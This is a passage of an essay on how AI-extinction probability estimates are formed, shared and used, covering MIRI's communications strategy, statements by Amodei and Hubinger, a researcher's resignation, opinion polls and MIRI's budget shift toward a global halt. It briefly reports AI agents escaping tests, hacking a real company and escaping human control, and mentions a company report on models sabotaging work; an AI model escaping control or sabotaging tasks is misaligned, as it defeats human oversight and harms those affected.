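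This kind of sorting can make a group more extreme without changing anyone's mind. Suppose five people put doom at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, for an average of 50%. If the two with the lowest estimates get tired of being told they don't understand the problem and leave, the average rises to 70%. A newcomer who takes the group's average as evidence will be misled. Geoffrey Miller, another of Clarke's readers, thought people's views might even shift away from those of outsiders they disliked. If Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI methods, says they can't lead to human-level AI, his critics may come to think human-level AI is closer.

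The forecaster who complained about polished arguments for doom suspected that pressure inside safety circles was also raising estimates. He noticed that people often became more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, and thought that leaders there treated short timelines and high risk as the "rational" conclusions. He had helped at a rationality camp for teenagers, and was disturbed by how open to strange ideas people became away from their normal lives. He argued that such isolation can make people accept false beliefs as easily as true ones. He had recently met someone who did badly on a calibration test but put the chance of doom by 2070 at 96%.

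These are anecdotes, and he warned that he was partly reacting to the community he had known between 2016 and 2019. People who move to the Bay Area to work on AI safety are probably already more worried than average, and they hear more of the arguments once they arrive. Bensinger accepted that some social pressure existed but thought the pressure outside these circles was stronger and pushed the other way. The idea of AI killing everyone had sounded very strange to him, and he had needed friends to discuss it with before he could weigh it properly. To separate the effect of social pressure from that of the arguments, someone would have to record people's estimates before they moved, then compare how those estimates changed with how they changed among similar people who read the same material at home.

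There is some evidence that people misjudge how common high estimates are. One commenter guessed that about 35% of full-time alignment researchers would put doom above 80%. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, only three of the 27 respondents who had done a lot of technical safety research gave a figure that high to either of his questions, and at least two of the three worked at MIRI. The survey was small, and people may have become gloomier between the survey and the guess. But another person in the same discussion had recently been to a lunch for 10 to 15 people who all put doom above 75%, and such a lunch could make the view seem normal. People who already expected doom had more reason to apply for a job at MIRI, so the concentration there doesn't show that its staff copy Yudkowsky.

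### When people keep their numbers to themselves

Asking people to stop giving numbers wouldn't stop beliefs from spreading, because listeners would guess from tone. One of Harms's readers described AI safety researchers who are cheerful and absorbed in technical work, and who never mention the danger. Acquaintances assume these researchers are optimistic, but some of the researchers privately think everyone will probably die. When asked how big the risk is, they say "high", which is also what a climate scientist might say about climate change. The reader disliked p(doom) as a joke about a serious subject, but found that asking for it usually revealed what people believed.

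A probability can also convey information that a simple verdict leaves out. In the game with the jar, the third player says "red" whichever ball she draws. If she had to announce a probability, she would say 89% after drawing a red ball and 67% after drawing a blue one. The next player could then work out which ball she had drawn, because everybody knows how she calculated the probability. With p(doom), listeners also need to hear the speaker's sources.

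Silence is especially misleading if only one side keeps quiet. Suppose five people think the risk is 10% and five think it is 80%. If three of the worried ones decide their view is too alarming to share, the average of the stated estimates will be 30% instead of 45%. Bensinger, who thinks high and low estimates deserve the same scrutiny, warned against norms that would make people with "concerning" views censor themselves. Garfinkel agreed that nobody should misrepresent how worried they are, although he thought inflated estimates were doing harm.

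A norm that very confident people must explain their estimates would be fair to both sides, and listeners would learn more from the explanations than from the numbers alone. The norm might be harder on the optimists, since Yudkowsky's reported 99.5% is 7.6 bits from even odds and Ball's 0.01% is 13.3 bits away. Ball could reply that extinction should start out as unlikely because most alarming predictions fail, and Yudkowsky could reply that this history is a poor guide to what happens when people build something smarter than themselves.

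People who will never study the question still need some summary of informed opinion. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* suggests that they defer to a rough consensus among people they trust, but not to mainstream AI experts, many of whom haven't followed the arguments. That advice could also mislead them, because people who find the arguments weak tend to leave the field. A busy reader might do better to ask researchers at several organisations, including some who studied the arguments and left. The reader might also give much less weight to ten colleagues who share the same reasons than to ten strangers with different ones.

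## What numbers and refusals do to credibility

Most people who learn about extinction risk from AI hear a sentence or two in a news story and decide whether to believe the speaker, without comparing different researchers' reasons. Someone who expects a catastrophe can give them a probability, as Hubinger did in September 2026, or state flatly what will happen if anyone builds superintelligence, as MIRI does. Official bodies often describe the danger without saying how likely it is.

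### MIRI's choice of bluntness

In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, published the institute's communications strategy, which aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Duleba feared that ordinary politics would reduce any proposal to a weak compromise. She thought governments would pass strong enough laws only if officials understood that misaligned smarter-than-human systems would kill everyone, including the officials' own children. In the meantime MIRI made a smaller request for an "off switch", meaning agreements and controls on computing power that would let governments stop dangerous work if they later chose to.

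MIRI most wanted to reach policymakers and their staff. Some couldn't assess the argument themselves, so Duleba also hoped to convince their advisers, particularly those with experience in national security. She didn't expect to win over most recognised AI experts and didn't think MIRI needed to. The general public mattered because elected officials want to please voters. She also wanted to keep arguing with highly technical readers, because only they could hold MIRI to a high standard.

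Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay close to opinions that were already respectable and save up credibility. She gave three reasons for refusing. First, many other organisations were already taking that approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. Second, she thought audiences were numb to ordinary politics and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Her third and most important reason was that a diluted message would never motivate measures as drastic as a worldwide halt. She accepted that some people would discount MIRI or stop inviting it, at least for a while, but expected it to keep a reputation for plain speaking.

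Her last reason is the most persuasive. An official who hears only that AI "poses serious risks" will probably think of inspections and safety standards, which is how governments handle most serious risks. Her claim about audiences is harder to accept, because she offered no evidence for it and her own team disagreed about how audiences think. Mitchell Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes senior staff who knew the many ways clever people misread MIRI's arguments, and new writers who had taught difficult subjects to ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. One colleague tried services for quickly testing messages, and Duleba held long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI. At the end of the year, the team still had untested ideas about what would persuade people.

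The strategy doesn't include a probability of doom, but a LessWrong post, *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, puts MIRI's estimate at about 99%. That is higher than any answer the five MIRI researchers gave in Bensinger's 2021 survey, though he asked about a somewhat different event. Declining to publish a number evidently doesn't stop people from attributing one to you, and theirs may be more extreme than yours would have been.

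The main worry in the post was that outsiders would hear experts disagree and ignore them all. If MIRI says that continuing will kill everyone, and researchers as serious as Shah and Christiano say that alignment may be feasible, outsiders may decide that nobody understands the problem. Publishing numbers might damage credibility less. An official who hears "99%" from one expert and "20%" from another learns that both consider the danger enormous, even though they disagree. If she hears "everyone will die" and "we can probably align it", she may think the second expert sees no danger.

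### A book title without a probability

Yudkowsky and Soares gave their 2025 book an unqualified title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title doesn't say how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or how sure the authors are. Reviewers still took it as a statement of near-certainty, and some thought the authors hadn't justified it.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%. Harms, the MIRI researcher who dislikes p(doom), explains in his reply that the blogger listed five things that could prevent doom and estimated the chance that each would do so if the ones before it had failed.

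| What could prevent doom | Chance that it does | Remaining chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses persuade people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| Superintelligence can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He considered himself very optimistic by the standards of people who had studied the subject, but still called it insane to run such a risk. He thought the average reader was much more likely to die from misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident.

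Harms replied that the blogger had confused a claim about the world with a claim about how confident readers should be. The book is a short introduction, and Harms thought a non-expert who finished it as pessimistic as its authors would be making a mistake. Their confidence came from years of searching for solutions without finding any, and one book can't give readers that experience. He also argued that overconfident authors can still be right, so calling them overconfident doesn't refute the title.

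This is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "If you drink that, you'll die." The claim is about the liquid, and a chemist could test it without asking how sure the doctor was. But the patient would feel misled if he later learned that the doctor had thought the chance was 60%. People normally make flat statements only when they are nearly sure, so listeners can reasonably ask whether the speaker should be that sure.

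The blogger's estimates also need adjusting before readers can compare them with the title. Besides the 2.6% for misalignment, he gave about 8% to people using AI to cause a similar disaster, which Harms pointed out would make the title just as true. If both dangers depend on superintelligence, which the blogger thought 90% likely, his chance of disaster given that someone builds it is (2.6 + 8) / 90, or about 12%. The title implies something close to 100%, so the two sides still disagree, but by less than the 2.6% alone suggests.

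The blogger also worried that the book left readers thinking they should try to ban superintelligence and that everything else was futile, when he thought alignment research was hugely important. Harms answered that he does alignment research at MIRI every day. He sees the dispute as being about whether present safety work is enough or developers must slow down sharply until researchers are less confused. Someone who reads the whole book might learn this, but many more people will see only the title.

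### Numbers from people who build AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given figures for years. Fortune (2023) quoted him as guessing that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He may have meant different things by going "wrong" and going "really, really badly", so the higher number doesn't show that he had become more pessimistic. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* remarked on how unconcerned he seemed about his own estimate.

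A year later Amodei called for a slowdown. In the sentence that PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) highlighted, he gave no percentage but said that another year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical levels could "greatly reduce the risk". His claim was conditional, like MIRI's, but it described what a slowdown might achieve, which his 25% did not.

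Hubinger's estimate reached far more people. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He called the risk from existing models "low" (PinkNews, *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

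Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Fortune (2026) gives 6.1 million for a nearly identical resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024, and about one million for one by Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma in February 2026. In *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge in public attention to AI risk, which company chiefs then increased by calling for a slowdown.

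Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that Coxon's warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it. The probability in Hubinger's reply is only one possible cause of the alarm. He also stated flatly that AI could kill all humans, admitted that his employer had no plan, and held a senior job at the company. Public anxiety was already high because AI agents had recently escaped from tests and hacked a real company.

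Axios also noticed that the 10% can be shorthand among AI researchers for great uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, but that to other people it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is misleading if it suggests that Hubinger had accident records to work from. It is still a fair way to ask what risk people should accept, because a passenger who learned that the airline's safety chief could only roughly guess the risk at 10% would have good reason to get off.

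Hubinger wrote "we" when he said that people at Anthropic believed AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" when he gave the probability. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* soon attributed his personal estimate to Anthropic, summarising it as a warning about what "his company believes". His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, tried to prevent this by stating that he was not speaking for Anthropic. Marks gave no number, and wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

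### Whether the numbers are hype

Critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports another version of the charge, that the companies want to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. The timing looked suspicious because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

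Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company vested, so he gained nothing from raising its value. Hubinger couldn't say the same, because he still worked there. But The Information thought his statement might complicate the share sale, which would make marketing an unlikely motive. Axios's reporters added that they had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened.

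The long history of concern about AI risk is better evidence than anyone's finances that the warnings aren't marketing. A researcher told Canadian members of parliament that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades, to before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to the record on openparliament.ca. The researcher allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. Typical answers in that survey were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and they were the same in 2023. Anthropic's marketing department is unlikely to have invented a number close to what researchers gave in an academic survey four years earlier, though the company could still benefit from repeating it.

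According to SiliconANGLE, the investor Azeem Azhar thought the best test of whether Anthropic believed its own warnings would be whether it listed the risk in the document it must file before selling shares. The test is useful because companies can be sued over what they leave out. But that also leads their lawyers to list every danger they can think of, so omitting extinction would be better evidence of what the company believed than including it. These filings also usually describe risks without giving probabilities, so investors would be unlikely to learn whether the company's estimate was closer to 10% or 0.1%.

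### Whether the numbers incriminate the speaker

A person can believe that Hubinger is sincere and think worse of him for it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport, a computer scientist, accused the company's staff of announcing that they were building a weapon of mass destruction, that they probably couldn't prevent an accident with it and that they had no interest in stopping. The last accusation is unfair to Hubinger, who had said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Newport was angry about the estimate even though he didn't believe it, since he doubts that agents based on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own.

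The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called the situation "not hypocrisy but a trap", in which nobody thinks they can stop alone because stopping would leave the lead to whoever worries least. Marks likewise said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Someone who wants to defend herself this way needs two probabilities. Suppose an engineer thinks the risk is 10% if her company continues and 12% if it quits and careless rivals take over. The 10% alone sounds like a confession, but the two figures together are an argument for staying. Critics can also dispute the figures. If her company's departure would slow the race and reduce the risk to 8%, then by the same reasoning she should stop. Hubinger published one number, so his readers couldn't tell whether he thought a departure would raise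 or lower the risk.

Newport rejects the choice between racing and quitting. He thinks the real danger comes from one kind of system, an agent with hacking tools, few safety checks and permission to run for days without supervision. He argues that the companies could abandon such agents and lose almost none of their expected revenue, because most customers don't need them. If he is right, the companies can escape the dilemma much more easily than they suggest. They would probably answer that they hope agents able to work alone for days will automate research, and that a rival who kept such agents would gain an advantage.

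### Evidence and something to do

Other critics cared less about probabilities than about missing details. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) criticizes Coxon for naming no project to shut down, no law to pass and no leader who had ignored a warning. A friend who covers the arts asked Forlini what people were supposed to do about the coming apocalypse, and Coxon's post didn't say. Forlini expected the post to produce more anxiety than change, although she respected Coxon for giving up his shares and hoped he would make it easier for others to speak. The journalist Taylor Lorenz feared that vague warnings would lead to "terrible policy".

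A more precise probability would not have satisfied them. If "could kill us all" became "has a 14% chance of killing us all," a legislator still wouldn't know what to ban, and a reporter still wouldn't have anything to verify. Axios similarly called the warnings impossible to validate. MIRI does ask for a specific policy, but it can't provide an inside account of what the companies have done. Coxon could have provided one, though a former employee who publishes internal documents may face legal trouble.

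The warnings drew some political response even without more detail. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Fortune (2026) quotes him arguing that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. His argument depends on who gave the warnings, not on the 10% figure. An outsider such as Soares can't make such an admission, however high his estimate.

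### How official bodies avoid a figure

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a panel of experts under Yoshua Bengio, gave no probability of its own that humanity would lose control of AI. It reported that some experts considered this implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the consequences would be so severe.

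This is a sensible way to describe disagreement among experts, since a single figure would have made them look more united than they were. But a minister can't tell from it how many experts hold each view, or whether a "modest" risk is 10% or 0.1%. The panel could have shown both the disagreement and its size by giving the range of published estimates and explaining why they differ.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps an online record of harm and danger from AI. It filed the September warnings as an "AI Hazard", meaning that harm was plausible but hadn't happened, according to the AI-generated explanation in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). That label helps someone sort thousands of news stories, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on prevention, because it would be the same whether the chance of catastrophe was one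 in ten or one in ten thousand.

Companies also tend to use words rather than numbers in formal documents. In a 2025 pilot report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, Anthropic judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. This is consistent with the view of Hubinger, who also called the risk from existing models low and was worried about what later ones could do. But an official who read only the company's report and a voter who heard only Hubinger's 10% would get opposite impressions of the company. Both would understand it better if Anthropic included in the report how quickly it expected the danger to grow.

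Even people who think p(doom) is meaningless find it hard to avoid comparisons. Yann LeCun has called any estimate of it a wild guess, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also quotes him as saying that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. That comparison is also an estimate, and listeners can't use it without guessing how likely he thinks nuclear war is.

### Experiments on trust and fear

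People who withhold numbers often fear that admitting uncertainty will make others trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this question, one of them run on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. Those shown the uncertainty noticed it, but they trusted the numbers and the source only slightly less, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words.

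This suggests that a speaker who says "somewhere between 5% and 30%" may lose less trust than one who says "nobody really knows". The evidence is indirect, because the experiments concerned facts for which data existed. Someone who trusts a statistical office's estimate of how many people moved to Britain last year has no similar reason to trust anyone's probability range for the end of the world.

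Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), showing participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. Throughout, they worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from everything else, but weaker evidence about lasting opinion, since reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from hearing the same warning for years.

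Neither experiment compared how credible people found the same speaker when that speaker gave a number, made a flat claim or refused to answer. MIRI would need that comparison to know whether its bluntness works, and Anthropic's staff would need it to know whether saying "10%" helps or hurts their credibility.

### What Americans think of AI

Opinion polls can't replace that experiment, but they show how the speakers' audience feels about AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys of randomly recruited people and found more negative than positive views in every one. In an Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. The size of the gap depended on the wording, partly because many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one.

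Roser also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 that asked how concerned people were that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". It found that 73% were concerned, including 38% who were very concerned. These figures measure concern rather than p(doom), since a person who puts the risk at 1% could sensibly be very concerned, and so could one who puts it at 90%. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast.

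Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans almost the same question about how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

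Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, when p(doom) reached the newspapers and Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late November 2022, also spread during 2023, and millions of people used a capable chatbot for the first time. People who were worried might have been thinking about extinction, their jobs or their children's homework.

The flat line after 2023 is just as hard to interpret. MIRI adopted its blunt strategy, Yudkowsky and Soares published their book and Amodei gave his 25%, yet concern barely changed. Perhaps none of these changed many minds, or perhaps they did while other people grew more relaxed as they got used to AI. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so someone could become convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone without changing her answer. The 2026 survey took place in June, before Coxon resigned.

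Opinion outside the United States gives another reason for caution. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries Gallup surveyed. People in those countries could read the same warnings online, but they may have seen fewer of them or may expect more from AI. The poll can't separate these explanations.

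Even a survey taken soon after a famous warning may not show the warning's effect. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September, less than two weeks after Hubinger gave his number. It found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. But by then people had also heard about the hacking incidents, Sanders's proposed ban and the company chiefs' calls for a slowdown, and many were already unhappy about jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

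## When a doom estimate changes what an organisation does

People can tell a pollster that the risks of AI are very serious without doing anything about them. Soares has acted on his estimate. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he has put nothing into this American retirement account in that time, and that he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

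An estimate like his affects a decision only if it crosses a threshold, as with the government considering safety rules. If a saver thinks a dollar would do her twice as much good in retirement as it would today, she should keep saving unless her chance of dying before then is above 50%.

### Choosing between two projects

An organisation faces the same kind of question when it decides what to work on. In an invented example, a charity can afford only one of two projects. Project A is alignment research, which would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points if alignment is easy and by 1 if it is hard. Project B is a campaign for a treaty, which would cut the risk by 2 points if alignment is easy and by 5 if it is hard. If q is the probability that alignment is hard, the expected cuts are:

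Project A: 10 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 10 − 9q

Project B: 2 × (1 − q) + 5 × q = 2 + 3q

The two are equal when q is two thirds. Above that, the campaign is better.

| Chance that alignment is hard | Research cuts risk by | Campaign cuts risk by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 60% | 4.6 points | 3.8 points |
| 70% | 3.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 95% | 1.45 points | 4.85 points |

A director's doom estimate should change which project they choose only if it crosses the threshold at which a different project becomes the better choice. If that threshold lies between 60% and 70%, directors with those two estimates should choose different projects, even though they nearly agree. A director who estimates 95% should choose the same project as the one who estimates 70%, although they would lose much more by choosing the wrong one.

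The charity's p(doom) isn't enough to decide between the campaign and the research, just as it wasn't enough to choose a policy for Ana and Ben, who both said 40% but had reason to prefer different policies. Two charities could both say 50% for different reasons. One might think alignment is 80% likely to be hard but expect governments to step in, while the other thinks it is only 50% likely to be hard. The first should run the campaign and the second should do the research, but a donor who knew only their p(doom) couldn't have guessed this.

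The answer also depends on who else is already doing the work. If hundreds of people are working on alignment, one more team might cut the risk by 1 point if alignment is easy and by 0.1 points if it is hard. The campaign would then be the better choice even for someone certain that alignment is easy. A pessimist might also stick to research because she is good at it and would lobby badly.

### From research to a call for a halt

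MIRI has faced this choice itself. From 2017 to 2020 it put most of its effort into new alignment projects that needed a lot of engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it their main work. MIRI began scaling back its research that winter and spent the next two years looking for better plans, supporting some smaller projects and debating other researchers, including in the dialogues where Shah typed "p(doom)".

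Yudkowsky published "Death With Dignity" 16 months after Soares's admission, so the post can't have caused MIRI's retreat from research. It reads more like advice on how to carry on afterwards.

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing. Later that year Bourgon attended a forum in the US Senate, which Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom) while senators and their staff took notes. Whatever the faults of such estimates, asking for them gave Schumer an easy way to raise the subject of extinction. Bourgon wrote that in January MIRI would not have predicted such interest.

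In a January 2024 strategy update written by Bourgon, MIRI (2024) set out a new plan with three aims. The first was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood far more about it and could keep it out of careless or malicious hands. The second was to explain the danger to a broad audience, mostly in support of the first. Research came third. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

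By the end of that year, MIRI was telling donors that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend the most advanced AI research. This official position is conditional, which makes it more useful for choosing a strategy than an overall p(doom) would be, because the condition identifies what MIRI is trying to change.

### Staff, money and plans

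MIRI's spending has changed much less than its work.

| Year | Spending | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Largest team |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | After cutting back research |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Hiring for policy and communications |
| 2025 | $7.1 million (expected) | Publication of the book |
| 2026 | $8 million (middle projection) | Further growth |

When MIRI launched a fundraiser in December 2025, its communications team had about seven full-time employees, including Soares and Yudkowsky (MIRI, 2025). A separate Technical Governance Team worked on questions such as how inspectors could monitor the computing power used to train AI. For 2026, MIRI expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research. Most of the research money was for governance work, though MIRI still supported what it called a small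 amount of technical alignment research.

The fundraiser, MIRI's first in six years, partly tested whether donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund its efforts at persuasion. It raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target, including a $1.6 million matching grant, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Of roughly 350 donors, 195 were new. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. The response from small donors was mixed, and MIRI's present financial security depends mainly on Moskovitz's gift.

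MIRI tries to keep two years' spending in reserve, even though Soares, its president, has stopped saving for his old age. The two decisions are compatible because they cover different periods. If the yearly risk were constant, an even chance of extinction within ten years would mean about a 13% chance within two. MIRI will probably get to use its reserve, which lets it hire people for long projects. On Soares's view, he is much less likely to benefit from a pension he can't touch for decades.

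By the middle of 2026 MIRI had started a daily news service, which it describes in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). The service covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, in the hope that readers who come for the ordinary news will become more willing to consider MIRI's larger claim. MIRI had also argued in the Washington newspaper *The Hill* that the United States should lead a global halt. Its governance researchers had drafted a sample treaty to show that a halt was feasible, and had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

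### Why MIRI turned to persuasion

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky imagined managers who heard a clear warning and carried on anyway, so getting people to hear the warning wasn't the main problem. Yet within two years MIRI had made warning people its main work.

MIRI explained the change to its newsletter readers in April 2024, saying it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop. Bourgon gave reasons for both shifts. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, which suggested there was less time for research. Most of MIRI's researchers gave dates for artificial general intelligence in an autumn 2023 poll, and the median was nine years away. Officials and ordinary people had reacted to the idea of extinction more sensibly than MIRI had feared, and Hinton, Bengio and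 the heads of the leading AI companies had publicly taken it seriously.

An organisation can reverse its priorities in this way while its p(doom) hardly moves. Suppose MIRI had given technical research a 2% chance of saving humanity and a treaty 0.5%, and later gave research 0.5% and a treaty 3%. If the two could not both succeed, the chance of survival would have risen from 2.5% to 3.5%. Anyone following MIRI's p(doom) would have seen it fall from 97.5% to 96.5%, or half a bit in Yudkowsky's measure, and might have concluded that nothing had changed. These figures are invented, but they fit Bourgon's remark that the situation still looked bleak, but a little less so than a year earlier.

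The change of audience also removes much of the apparent contradiction. Persuasion was a poor plan when the listeners were managers at individual companies, who could do little because stopping alone may only let a competitor take the lead. A group of governments convinced by the warning can stop everyone, even without a method for aligning a superintelligence. However, Yudkowsky had doubted in 2022 that delay would achieve much, and supporters of a treaty still need some answer to his question about what happens next.

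He and Soares think people at their present level of ability shouldn't attempt alignment. They think humanity should first make people smarter, for instance by running copies of human brains on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. Bourgon noted that others at MIRI had varying amounts of hope in this idea, so it isn't the institute's official plan. Readers of the update asked why MIRI didn't work on brain copying directly. Others replied that the technology was decades away and dangerous AI perhaps only years away, which is an argument for getting the halt first.

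Time matters to more conventional research too. If researchers had a 2% chance each year of making the breakthrough that alignment needs, their chance of making it would be about 17% within nine years and 64% within fifty. This is the best argument that MIRI has postponed the usefulness of technical work rather than abandoned it. It is also a reason to keep some researchers employed, since a treaty would be more useful if people were ready to use the time it provided.

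The post seems to explain little of the change. MIRI had cut its research before the post appeared, and the events that made governments look persuadable came after it. In a later statement, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf, MIRI governance researcher Aaron Scher writes that policymakers had only recently become aware of a danger that the institute had warned about for more than twenty years, which suggests that MIRI changed course because an opportunity had appeared.

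The post may have made the move easier. It had already put Yudkowsky's pessimism bluntly on record, so the *Time* article was less of a departure than it would otherwise have been. Bourgon's reason for choosing policy also resembles the post's advice to do whatever most improves poor odds without pretending that they are good. But someone who had never read the post could give the same reason for choosing the least bad plan.

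### People who kept working on the technology

One MIRI colleague disagreed with the decision in a note attached to the strategy update. The colleague accepted that public communication could help in the short term but thought MIRI was best at research, and wanted more experiments and technical work that regulators could use to write safety standards. The colleague expected such evidence to persuade scientific advisers and AI company leaders more effectively than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. They also expected more from influencing those companies than from major regulation in the next one to three years.

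Almost three years later, the forecast about regulation looks fairly accurate. Senator Bernie Sanders told an online forum in April 2026 that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. The companies have moved further, at least in their public statements. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and by autumn the heads of several companies had called for a slowdown. Why they moved is less clear. In its newsletter, MIRI connects the change in the public conversation with Coxon's resignation and a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped human control, and neither resulted from a campaign or a safety standard.

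A reader of the copy that MIRI posted on LessWrong raised a more basic objection. They suspected that MIRI was too attached to its own way of describing the problem and had mistaken the failure of its approach for evidence that every approach would fail. Hard scientific questions often look hopeless until somebody suddenly answers them. This is a fair warning for anyone reading the 2020 admission, which concerned one institute's research. MIRI would answer that it found the rest of the field's work no more promising, but the same people made that judgement using the same description of the problem.

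Researchers with lower estimates have generally found it easier to stay with technical work. Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance of takeover and Hubinger's of a more than 10% chance of extinction don't measure how hard alignment is, but both are compatible with a substantial chance that good research prevents disaster. Hubinger's team also works inside Anthropic, so it can study the most capable systems and change how the company trains them, which an outside institute can't easily do.

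However, estimates are only loosely connected to careers, because someone can think a field will probably fail and still think a particular person should join it. Harms does alignment research at MIRI despite his much higher estimate. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety work, and used to send it applicants who didn't fit MIRI's narrower interests.

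People who want governments to step in also disagree with one another. MIRI's governance team compared four ways the world might handle advanced AI and concluded that only a global halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 another group proposed that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown". Under this plan, several companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but progress that might otherwise take a year would take perhaps a decade. Technical safety work would continue while the systems were being developed.

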